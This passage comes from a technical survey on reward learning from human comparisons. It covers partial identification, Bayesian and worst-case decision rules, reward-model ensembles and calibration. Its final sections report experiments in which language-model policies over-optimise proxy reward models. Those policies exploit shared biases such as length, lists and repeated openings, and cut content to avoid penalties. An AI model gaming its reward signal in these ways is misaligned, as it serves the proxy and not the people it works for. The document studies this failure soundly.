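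The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the policy can give. Suppose $\eta=10$ and nearly all raters value a popular response at 1, a mildly useful one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0. One rater in 5,000 values only the niche response, at 1. Almost every comparison includes the popular response, and the niche response beats it slightly more often than the mildly useful one does, because of those few raters. Reward learning therefore scores the niche response above the mildly useful one. If the base policy almost never gives the popular response and the KL limit keeps it rare, training moves towards the niche response, even though its average reward is 1/500 of the mildly useful one's. The example is contrived, because for every comparison between the niche and mildly useful responses, raters must compare each of them with the popular one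 about 21,000 times.

Distortion also depends on what counts as zero reward, which comparisons do not determine. In the example with a hidden best response, adding 1 to every reward leaves the votes unchanged but reduces distortion from 5 to 1.07. Doubling every reward doubles both averages in the ratio, so distortion stays the same. Regret does not change when a constant is added to every reward, but it doubles when every reward is doubled.

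As Brodkey and Tamez (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the guarantee covers the average across all raters but does not extend to subgroups, so a Nash policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly.

The assumption about noise also matters, because if raters never make mistakes, even the best voting rules have a distortion that grows with the number of responses. This is a serious problem for language models. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids it by assuming that every rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The distortion bounds can then depend on the number of features, so adding duplicate responses does not worsen them.

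### Pessimistic training

Some methods for training on preference data also maximise a worst case, but mainly to guard against sampling error. In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proposed a well-known version in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit a linear reward, form a confidence set around the estimated weights, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. They measure values relative to a reference point, which removes the free constant.

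Suppose A's estimated advantage over the reference is 1, with a standard error of 0.5 because raters rarely saw A. B's estimated advantage is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.1. A pessimistic developer compares lower limits set two standard errors below the estimates. These are 0 for A and 0.6 for B, so the developer chooses B. With 100 times as many comparisons and the same estimates, the standard errors are a tenth as large. The lower limits become 0.9 for A and 0.78 for B, and the developer chooses A.

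More data would not change the choice in this way if the uncertainty came from partial identification, as in the skipped-comparison example. The confidence set also relies on the rater model being correct. If raters systematically overlook a certain kind of error, more data narrow the confidence set without making it more likely to contain the true reward.

The two kinds of protection overlap for responses outside the support. Comparisons don't constrain some of the weights that determine these responses' scores, so the confidence set stays wide in those directions and a pessimistic policy avoids those responses. Later methods can have a similar effect without computing a confidence set. For example, χPO, which Audrey Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises large departures from the base policy more heavily than the usual KL penalty does.

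### The charge of excessive caution

Critics often complain that worst-case reasoning paralyses the decision maker. Montiel Olea and colleagues themselves describe maximin as "ultra-pessimistic", since it can mean keeping the existing treatment whatever the data show. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports a related criticism, that the worst case in a minimax proof is often a bizarre distribution that would be implausible in practice.

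The charge of paralysis is much stronger against maximin than against minimax regret. If the developer in the skipped-comparison example currently gives response B and uses it as the baseline, a developer following maximin keeps B, because A might be worse by 0.08. Under minimax regret, the developer switches to A 90% of the time, because keeping B could forgo a gain of 0.75. Regret includes missed improvements as losses, so the rule doesn't favor keeping the current response by default.

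Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, use a more cautious version of regret. They minimise the worst-case average of squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. Their rule always divides a population between a new treatment and the existing one. If the effect is point identified and the estimate is one standard error above zero, 92% of people receive the new treatment. Under partial identification the share is smaller, and as the identified set widens it moves towards half, so great uncertainty does not automatically favour the existing treatment.

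How cautious the rules are also depends on the maintained assumptions, which the developer can defend or revise. Under the earlier assumption that between 40% and 60% of the skippers favour A, the reward gap must be positive, and both rules choose A. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that hedging offers little protection when the identified set contains every reward. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing the data, using only the distributions that remain possible.

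None of these replies helps with a candidate that is possible but very unlikely. Suppose the developer in the example with A, B and C cannot rule out a third reward, under which B is worth 100 and the other responses are worth nothing. Minimax regret, which never gave B before, then gives it 91% of the time. It would do so whether the third reward's chance of being true were one in two or one in a million, because the rule uses only the list of candidates and what each implies. The developer can remove the third reward from the list or let it dominate the choice, but cannot give it a small weight.

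## The case for putting probabilities on the candidate rewards

A Bayesian developer can give a far-fetched candidate reward a small probability. The developer assigns a probability to each reward in the identified set, averages each response's value over the rewards, and picks the response with the highest average. Suppose $r_1$ has probability 60% and $r_2$ has 40%. A averages 6, C averages 5 and B averages 3.2, so the developer picks A. Adding the third reward, under which B is worth 100 and the other responses are worth 0, changes this choice only if that reward's probability is above about 2.7%. If its probability is one in a million, it raises B's average by about 0.0001.

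As long as the averages are finite, this rule always produces a decision, even when no response is best under every candidate. The free constant doesn't affect the choice, because adding 10 to every value under $r_2$ raises all three averages by 4. The probabilities also let a developer calculate the value of further information. A developer who learned which of the first two rewards is true would pick A for a value of 10 or B for a value of 8. That averages 9.2, compared with 6 for choosing now, so further information is worth up to 3.2.

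The Bayesian rule also works with standard training. Averaging the KL-penalised objective over the candidate rewards is the same as using their average in that objective, so the developer can train on that single reward.

The developer's choice still depends on the unit of reward. If every value under $r_2$ triples, B's average rises to 9.6 and the developer switches to B. When the feedback doesn't determine the scale, the developer also needs a belief about how much is at stake under each candidate.

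### Learning a reward by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data. For comparisons $D$ and the Bradley–Terry model, the rule is

$$p(r\mid D)\;\propto\;p(r)\,\prod_{i}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The developer weights each reward by how well it predicted the raters' choices. Suppose A is either better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and the developer considers both equally likely. A vote for A is $e\approx 2.7$ times as probable if A is better than if it is worse. One vote for A therefore raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 73%, and three votes raise it to 95%.

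An exact posterior over all the weights of a large network is infeasible to compute, so developers often use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights and widest in the directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to a reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters, and leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

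The prior matters most where the comparisons are least informative. Suppose the true reward depends on accuracy and warmth, the prior treats their weights as independent, and warmth never varied in the comparisons. More comparisons narrow the posterior for accuracy's weight, but the posterior for warmth's weight stays equal to its prior. A developer whose prior for warmth's weight has a standard deviation of 1 will still report 1 after seeing the data, and one whose prior has a standard deviation of 10 will still report 10.

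### The part of the prior that data never revise

This is the central difficulty with the Bayesian approach. Let $\theta$ be the parameter of interest and $P$ the distribution of the data. The posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\int p(\theta\mid P)\;p(P\mid D)\,dP.$$

The data change the developer's beliefs about the distribution, $p(P\mid D)$, and therefore about which identified set is correct, but they never change the developer's beliefs about where in that set the parameter lies, $p(\theta\mid P)$, because every value in the set predicts the same data.

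In the example where 20% of raters skipped a comparison, A's true win rate is $0.48+0.2q$, where $q$ is the unknown share of skippers who would have chosen A. A wins overall if $q$ is above 10%. The table shows what four developers would conclude from unlimited data. Beta distributions are a standard family of priors for a share. Beta(1, 3), for example, favours low values.

| Prior for $q$ | Average $q$ | Chance that A wins overall | Average win rate of A | Choice |
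|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 90% | 0.58 | A |
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 80% | 0.58 | A |
| Beta(1, 3) | 25% | 73% | 0.53 | A |
| Beta(1, 20) | 5% | 12% | 0.49 | B |

More data of the same kind would not make these developers agree. With only 1,000 raters, the uniform and Beta(1, 3) priors already give chances within about half a percentage point of those in the table. Claiming ignorance would not settle the disagreement either, because statisticians use both the uniform and the Beta(½, ½) distributions as priors for someone who knows nothing about a share. The chances those two priors give here differ by 10 percentage points.

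Prior beliefs about skippers may depend on the votes. A developer who thinks skippers resemble other raters will raise the estimate of $q$ when more of those raters choose A. But the developer can't use the votes to test whether the two groups are alike.

A Bayesian can reply that developers usually know something relevant. If a developer once paid skippers in a similar project to answer, and a quarter of them chose the longer response, an average $q$ of 25% is a reasonable starting point when A is long. Worst-case rules use such knowledge only if it rules out some candidates. The table also shows that the choice depends only on whether the expected share of skippers who favour A is above about 10%. If it is, the developer should choose A. Many people who disagree about the exact prior could agree on whether the expected share is above that threshold.

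### Credible intervals inside the identified set

Bayesians report uncertainty as a credible interval, which contains the parameter with, say, 95% probability given the prior and the data. When a parameter is point identified and the sample is large, credible and confidence intervals are nearly the same under standard conditions. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this is not true under partial identification. In large samples, a credible set of the most probable values leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a confidence set extends slightly beyond it.

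With unlimited data and the Beta(1, 3) prior, the 95% credible interval for A's win rate is [0.48, 0.61], although every value from 0.48 to 0.68 fits the data equally well. If 80% of skippers would have chosen A, the true win rate is 0.64, and the interval misses it in almost every large sample. A developer who holds this prior can reply that such a high share seemed very unlikely from the start. But someone who reads only the interval can't tell that the prior, not the votes, excluded 0.64.

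Some Bayesian methods avoid this conflict. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) finds that some credible sets based on flat priors have correct coverage. If the prior is flat over all the parameters jointly, observationally equivalent values have the same posterior density, so a set of the most probable values cannot include one and exclude another. In the example, the set would contain every $q$ from 0 to 1.

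Bayesians can also infer the identified set itself. The data determine the set, so they don't need a prior on positions inside it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that in large samples, credible sets for the identified set also work as confidence sets. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) extends this approach to a broad class of choice models, including models of games with several equilibria and of people who consider only some of their options. The method places a prior on the choice probabilities alone, and each draw of those probabilities implies an identified set.

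### Using every prior that agrees about the data

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep one prior for the part that data can revise and combine it with every possible prior for the rest. This produces a whole class of posteriors. They summarise the class by the lowest and highest probability that any of its members gives to a claim:

$$\text{lowest}=\Pr\big(\Theta_I(P)\subseteq K\mid D\big),\qquad \text{highest}=\Pr\big(\Theta_I(P)\cap K\neq\emptyset\mid D\big),$$

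where $K$ contains the parameter values that make the claim true. To make the claim as improbable as possible, an opponent would put all the probability outside $K$, but cannot do so when the whole identified set lies inside $K$. The lowest probability is therefore the chance that the set lies entirely inside. The highest is the chance that the set contains at least one value in $K$.

With 1,000 raters, 20% of whom skip, and little prior information about the vote shares, the probability that A wins overall ranges from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the prior for the skippers. The lower figure falls towards zero as the sample grows and it becomes certain that the identified set extends below 0.5. If only 10% skip and 60% of the rest still choose A, every prior in the class gives a probability of at least 99%. The developer can then report that A is better without choosing a prior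 for the skippers.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much of a Bayesian's apparent precision comes from the prior. They calculate the percentage by which one prior's credible interval is narrower than an interval that has at least the same probability under every prior. With unlimited data, the Beta(1, 3) prior gives $1-0.126/0.2\approx 37\%$, so an untestable belief removes more than a third of the width. The uniform prior gives only 5%.

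Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a model of how changes in monetary policy affect the economy. Such studies often assume only the direction of some effects. They found that these assumptions alone did little to narrow down the response of output, so the standard Bayesian results depended largely on the unrevisable prior. They also reported 90% intervals that hold for every prior, and all of these included zero.

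A developer who uses all these priors to make a decision faces the previous section's problem again. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on the following equality for the expected loss from choosing $x$:

$$\sup_{\text{priors}}\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(r,x)\mid D\big]=\mathbb E_{P\mid D}\Big[\max_{r\in\mathcal R(P)}\mathcal L(r,x)\Big].$$

The worst average loss over the priors equals the average, over plausible identified sets, of the worst loss in each set. With unlimited data, only one set remains, so if the loss is regret, minimising this worst average is minimax regret. The reward under which B is worth 100 again has its full effect on the choice, because the class includes a prior that gives it probability one.

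Giacomini and Kitagawa do not argue that researchers should prefer many priors to one. In *Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019), they and Harald Uhlig observe that a single prior and complete ambiguity can each misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose a middle course that uses sets of priors that still express a probabilistic belief. For instance, a developer might accept both the uniform and the Beta(1, 3) priors but reject the idea that nearly all skippers prefer B. The chance that A wins would then range from 73% to 90%, and the developer would choose A throughout that range.

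### Ensembles of reward models

Developers rarely write down a prior over rewards. More often, they train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Such an ensemble is an informal sample of the rewards that fit the feedback.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated rater. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and labelled pairs of responses. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty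 proportional to the variance.

One test generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the true reward as the number of responses grew, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 to prevent such a decline, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

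Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the developer's distribution over a response's reward with a worse one but pays a cost for moving far from the original. The response's adjusted score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

They set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two could differ. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty.

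Suppose four reward models give a response a score of 2 and a fifth gives it 0.

| Rule | Score if $\beta=1$ | Score if $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Full formula | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Variance penalty | 1.20 | −2.40 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

If all five models give another response a score of 1.5, a developer who uses the mean prefers the first response, but one who uses any of the other rules prefers the second. With a small $\beta$, the variance penalty can push a response's score below all five models' scores, and so below any weighted average of them. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

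The mean is the ordinary Bayesian choice if the five models are equally likely to be correct, so choosing another rule implies distrust of the ensemble itself. When all five models give the same score, every rule returns that score, even if it is wrong.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how often this happens. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, and the third used labels for factual consistency. They also pushed the sum of the scores in each compared pair towards zero, because the free constant would otherwise make the lowest or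 median score across models meaningless.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the two tasks with human comparisons, models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data therefore differed widely in how they scored the responses a developer would select.

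Varying the pretraining also made ensembles more useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidates, then compared it with a summary from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. When the researchers used a separate language model to judge the results of reinforcement learning, they found more cases where further training made responses worse.

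Even the more varied ensembles rewarded the same undesirable features. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists. After training, lists appeared in roughly half the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble and from three of the policies trained on its individual members. In the Reddit task, training on an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. In the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, since a summary with less information contains fewer errors.

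Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, partly because they used human comparisons and looked for specific bad behaviours that ensembles fail to prevent. Coste and colleagues' simulation reversed labels at random, so the reversals did not consistently favour any kind of response. But human raters can share a bias, and every ensemble member trained on their comparisons will learn it.

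Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that adding members does not help with such errors. As an ensemble grows, the result of training on its mean approaches the result of training on the average reward that the whole procedure would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. If the procedure is unbiased, the policy approaches the one trained on the true reward. Suppose instead that every member overrates long responses by 1 and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45 with five members and 0.1 with 100, but the ensemble still overrates long responses by 1.

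Disagreement among ensemble members understates the width of the identified set. If every member fits the feedback, their scores all lie inside the set. They usually span much less than its full width, because changing the random seed produces only the rewards that one architecture, pretraining method and dataset tend to yield. Outside the support of the comparisons, the feedback allows many other scores, but similar networks extrapolate in similar ways.

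The skipped comparison shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters answer, and a developer resamples their answers many times and fits a reward gap to each sample. The estimates cluster around 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so nearly all of them favour A. Counting every skip as a vote for B gives a gap of −0.08, and counting every skip as a vote for A gives 0.75. Two models fitted under these opposite assumptions span the identified set, but a hundred models fitted only to the answers would not. An ensemble represents partial identification better if its members make different assumptions about raters, though the developer must think of those assumptions.

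### What calibration can check

Developers can test a reward model's stated uncertainty by checking its calibration. The model is calibrated if responses that it gives a 70% chance of winning a comparison win about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of ensemble and Bayesian reward model on accuracy and calibration. Model size and starting point mattered most, ahead of the method for estimating uncertainty. Most earlier projects started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that many would have done better with a model already tuned to score responses.

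Other recent methods produce intervals directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets aside 20% of the training data to calibrate its estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for rewards when some raters are more reliable than others. Among several responses, it picks the one with the highest lower limit. Its assumptions include a linear reward and a partly known formula for each rater's reliability, which together identify the reward, so the intervals measure sampling error and shrink towards zero width as comparisons accumulate.

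Good calibration on held-out comparisons does not show that a reward model's uncertainty is right elsewhere. If the model gives response A a 60% chance of winning, and 60% of the raters who answer choose A, the model is perfectly calibrated on those answers, whatever the raters who skipped the comparison would have chosen. Good calibration on held-out comparisons also does not show that the model's uncertainty is right for a new style of response that a policy discovers during training. The developer can check that only by having raters compare responses written in that style.

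## Where the econometric framework stops fitting: the learner decides which answers are compared

When a developer has raters compare a new style of response, both the distribution of the data and the identified set change. Econometricians usually define the set relative to one distribution, produced by a market or survey that does not depend on their estimates. In reward learning, the policy generates the responses, the developer picks which of them raters compare, and the fitted reward then changes the policy. The data therefore change from one training round to the next even if raters always answer any given question the same way.

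### The identified set as a function of the questions

Let the design $D_t$ be the probabilities with which different questions appear in round $t$. A question $z$ could be a prompt with two responses, a prompt with three, or the same pair shown twice. Write $p_r(\cdot\mid z)$ for the distribution of answers to $z$ if the true reward is $r$, and $p(\cdot\mid z)$ for the actual distribution. With unlimited answers in every round, the identified set after round $T$ is

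$$\mathcal R_T=\big\{r:\; p_r(\cdot\mid z)=p(\cdot\mid z)\ \text{ for every } z \text{ that } D_1,\dots,D_T \text{ ask with positive probability}\big\}.$$

A new question can remove rewards from this set but never add any, and repeating an old question does not change the set. For example, if raters have compared A with B and C with D, more votes on those pairs still leave two free constants, while comparing B with C reduces them to one.

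### Questions that more of the same cannot replace

Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B. Saravanan and colleagues showed that several kinds of rater population could produce this vote, and two changes to the question help tell them apart. The developer can let raters say they have no preference, or force a choice and show each rater the same pair twice.

| Population | Votes for A, B and "no preference" | Raters who give the same answer twice |
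|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses A 70% of the time | 70%, 30%, 0% | 58% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70%, 30%, 0% | 100% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 40%, 0%, 60% | 70% |

The extra option separates only the last population from the other two, while asking the same question again separates all three. This assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

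Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much two comparisons per rater can reveal when raters weigh the same features differently. Each rater has a vector of weights $\theta$ of length 1 and chooses the response with the higher reward. The developer can construct a pair of responses whose feature difference points in any direction $q$. If $Q(q)$ is the share of raters who prefer the first response in such a pair, the average weights are

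$$\mathbb E[\theta]=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb E_q\big[\,Q(q)\,q\,\big],$$

where $q$ is a random direction and $c_d$ is a known constant that depends on the number of features. The formula works because a single rater accepts exactly the directions within 90 degrees of their own weights, and the average of those directions points along the weights. Averaging over raters then gives the average weights, so one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average reward. Pooled votes did not reveal average reward in the earlier examples because some raters had much more at stake than others. Ge and colleagues rule that out by giving every rater's weights the same length.

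One comparison per rater does not reveal how raters differ. In one population, half the raters want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. Any single comparison that varies both features splits the vote evenly in both populations. Two comparisons per rater can distinguish the populations if the more formal response is slightly longer in one pair and slightly shorter in the other. Everyone who picks the more formal response in one pair will also pick it in the other if the population cares about formality, but nobody will if it cares about length.

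Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights, even when raters make Bradley–Terry errors. One comparison per rater is enough if raters report whether their preference is stronger than a fixed threshold, and almost any threshold works. These results require the developer to be able to produce any feature difference on request, which is difficult when, for example, two answers must differ only in formality.

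Choices among three responses can show how raters' opinions of those responses are correlated, which pairwise votes cannot. Suppose B is a paraphrase of A, C is quite different, and every pair splits the vote evenly. C is the favourite of about half of all raters if those who like A also like B, but of only a third if each rater's opinions of the three responses are unrelated and vary equally. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards follow a joint normal distribution across raters, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise votes, while best-of-three choices identify both, up to a common scale and an amount added to every reward. A developer who knows the correlations can use one person's past choices to predict which other responses that person will like.

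Raters also reveal something by how long they take. In a drift-diffusion model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence whose average speed and direction are given by the reward difference $\Delta$. The rater chooses $y_1$ when the total reaches ½ and $y_2$ when it reaches −½. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, and

$$\Delta=\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)-\tfrac12}{\text{average response time}}.$$

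*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this relationship to adapt a reward model to new types of rater, after proving that votes alone cannot always do so.

Response times help most when strength of preference matters. In the earlier example where 70% of raters gain 1 from A and 30% lose 10, A wins 51% of the votes. Under the drift-diffusion model, the minority would take 0.05 units of time to decide on average, and the majority 0.23. If the minority lost 100 instead, the vote share would barely change, but their average time would fall to 0.005. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives an estimator of the average preference among anonymous raters with different rewards. The estimator works only if all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding, though the developer can learn that amount from the data.

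That condition is doubtful for long texts. A rater may answer quickly because one response is far better or because they read only the first line of each. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* showed that votes alone cannot separate reward from inattention. Response times help only if the developer has a credible model of how people spend their time, and standard preference datasets do not yet record response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a more modest reason to start recording them. They reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward that votes alone would eventually identify.

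For demonstrations, a new environment is the equivalent of a new question, as in the earlier example with actions $a$ and $b$. Adding an environment identifies more of the reward only if the demonstrator wants the same things in both environments and understands where actions lead in each.

### Choosing the next question

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists active queries among the advantages of interactive feedback over demonstrations. A developer who can ask any question still has to decide which answers would be most useful.

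In the example where reward depends on accuracy and brevity, with accuracy's weight set to 1, error-free comparisons left brevity's weight $w$ between 0.5 and 2. The developer is considering a new response that gains 1 in accuracy and loses 1 in brevity, so its advantage, $1-w$, lies between −1 and 0.5. Asking whether a gain of 1.25 in accuracy is worth a loss of 1 in brevity would cut the range of $w$ in half. But if the rater says yes, the new response could still be anywhere from 0.25 worse to 0.5 better. Asking whether a gain of 1 is worth a loss of 1 divides the range less evenly but settles the choice whatever the rater says.

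Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier built a method on this idea in 2009 for tasks with many steps. The system computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, selects a question to reduce that regret, and repeats until the regret is low enough. Each question was whether the reward for a particular step was above some number. The method can stop long before it has identified the reward, which saves raters' time but ties the result to one decision. In the example, if a rater accepts the even trade, $w$ can still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the policy later produces a response that gains 0.7 in accuracy and loses 1 in brevity, the developer has to ask again.

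Choosing questions well does not remove every ambiguity. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies how few comparisons a learner needs to find the best $k$ items when it can use each answer to choose the next pair. The scores in the paper's model are still identifiable only up to an additive constant, because the learner can only ask for comparisons.

### A response that nobody compared

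The policy also affects how much the unanswered questions matter. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, raters' comparisons show that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ by 0.4, and nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. A policy gives $y_3$ with probability $q$ and $y_1$ otherwise. Its improvement over always giving $y_2$ is

$$(1-q)\,r_1+q\,r_3-r_2 \;=\; 0.4+q\,(r_3-r_1).$$

Because $r_1$ must be at least 0.4, the difference $r_3-r_1$ can be anything from −1 to 0.6.

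| Probability of $y_3$ | Improvement over always giving $y_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.60 to 1.00 |

The identified set for the rewards is the same in every row. Only the policy changes, and this changes the width of the bounds, which is $1.6q$. The policy is certain to be an improvement if $q$ is below 0.4.

Training can push $q$ past that point. A reward model that scores the three responses at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 fits the comparisons perfectly, since only the gap between the first two scores has to be right. Suppose the base policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ each 45% of the time and $y_3$ 10% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training raises the probability of $y_3$ to 14%, and the new policy does 0.12 to 0.35 better than always giving $y_2$. With a weight of 0.1, the probability of $y_3$ rises to 62%, and the new policy does anywhere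 from 0.22 worse to 0.77 better than always giving $y_2$.

If the model had scored $y_3$ too low, training would have made that response rarer, and the error would have mattered less. Optimisation therefore tends to select responses that the model scores too high, even if the model's errors average zero over all responses.

### Experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is when further training against a reward model lowers the true reward. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated rater, because human labels would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models learned from 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimised responses against a proxy and recorded the gold reward.

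The gold reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When the researchers generated $n$ responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-$n$, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d\,(a-b\log d)$, which takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to lose the whole gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

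Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward of 1 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires another kind of error.

A reward model's errors may occur on rare responses. Suppose a model scores responses correctly except for one in a thousand, which is the worst but gets the top score. The model is about 99.8% accurate on random pairs of responses. Yet best-of-10 selects the bad kind of response about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selects it 63% of the time, because it wins whenever it is among the candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, similarly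 assume that the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. They prove that best-of-$n$ achieves the best possible win rate against the base policy if the developer tunes $n$, but remains vulnerable when $n$ is too large. They also propose a variant with a penalty that prevents performance from declining as $n$ grows.

In these settings the base policy gives every relevant response some probability, so unlimited comparisons would eventually cover them all. In that sense overoptimisation is a problem of finite data. But the number of possible responses is so large that most of them might as well be outside the support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how little more data then help. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes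 a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. After $M$ comparisons, and within a KL limit of $K$, no policy can improve on the base policy by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The amount of data puts a ceiling on reward because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. For any other response, the best guess remains the average reward, so a policy can do no better than find the best response that raters saw. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every response were relevant to every prompt, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also implies that a developer should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. A larger $K$ cannot raise the ceiling and increases the risk of overoptimisation.

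Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed the square root of $\log M$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the experiment supports very slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The theory's independence assumption is pessimistic, because a real reward model can learn about one response from votes on similar ones.

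High accuracy on existing comparisons is a poor guide to which reward model will produce the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models that judged short stories after reasoning with others that gave a verdict immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating from the same gold judge. Those policies also lost an average of 130 rating points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. Within one training run for a reasoning judge, a version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

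The experiment does not show that reasoning caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. It also does not show that people would prefer the winning policies. When a different language model compared the stories, the policies trained by immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories written by such a policy at its peak began with the same line, and the gold judge evidently did not penalize this.

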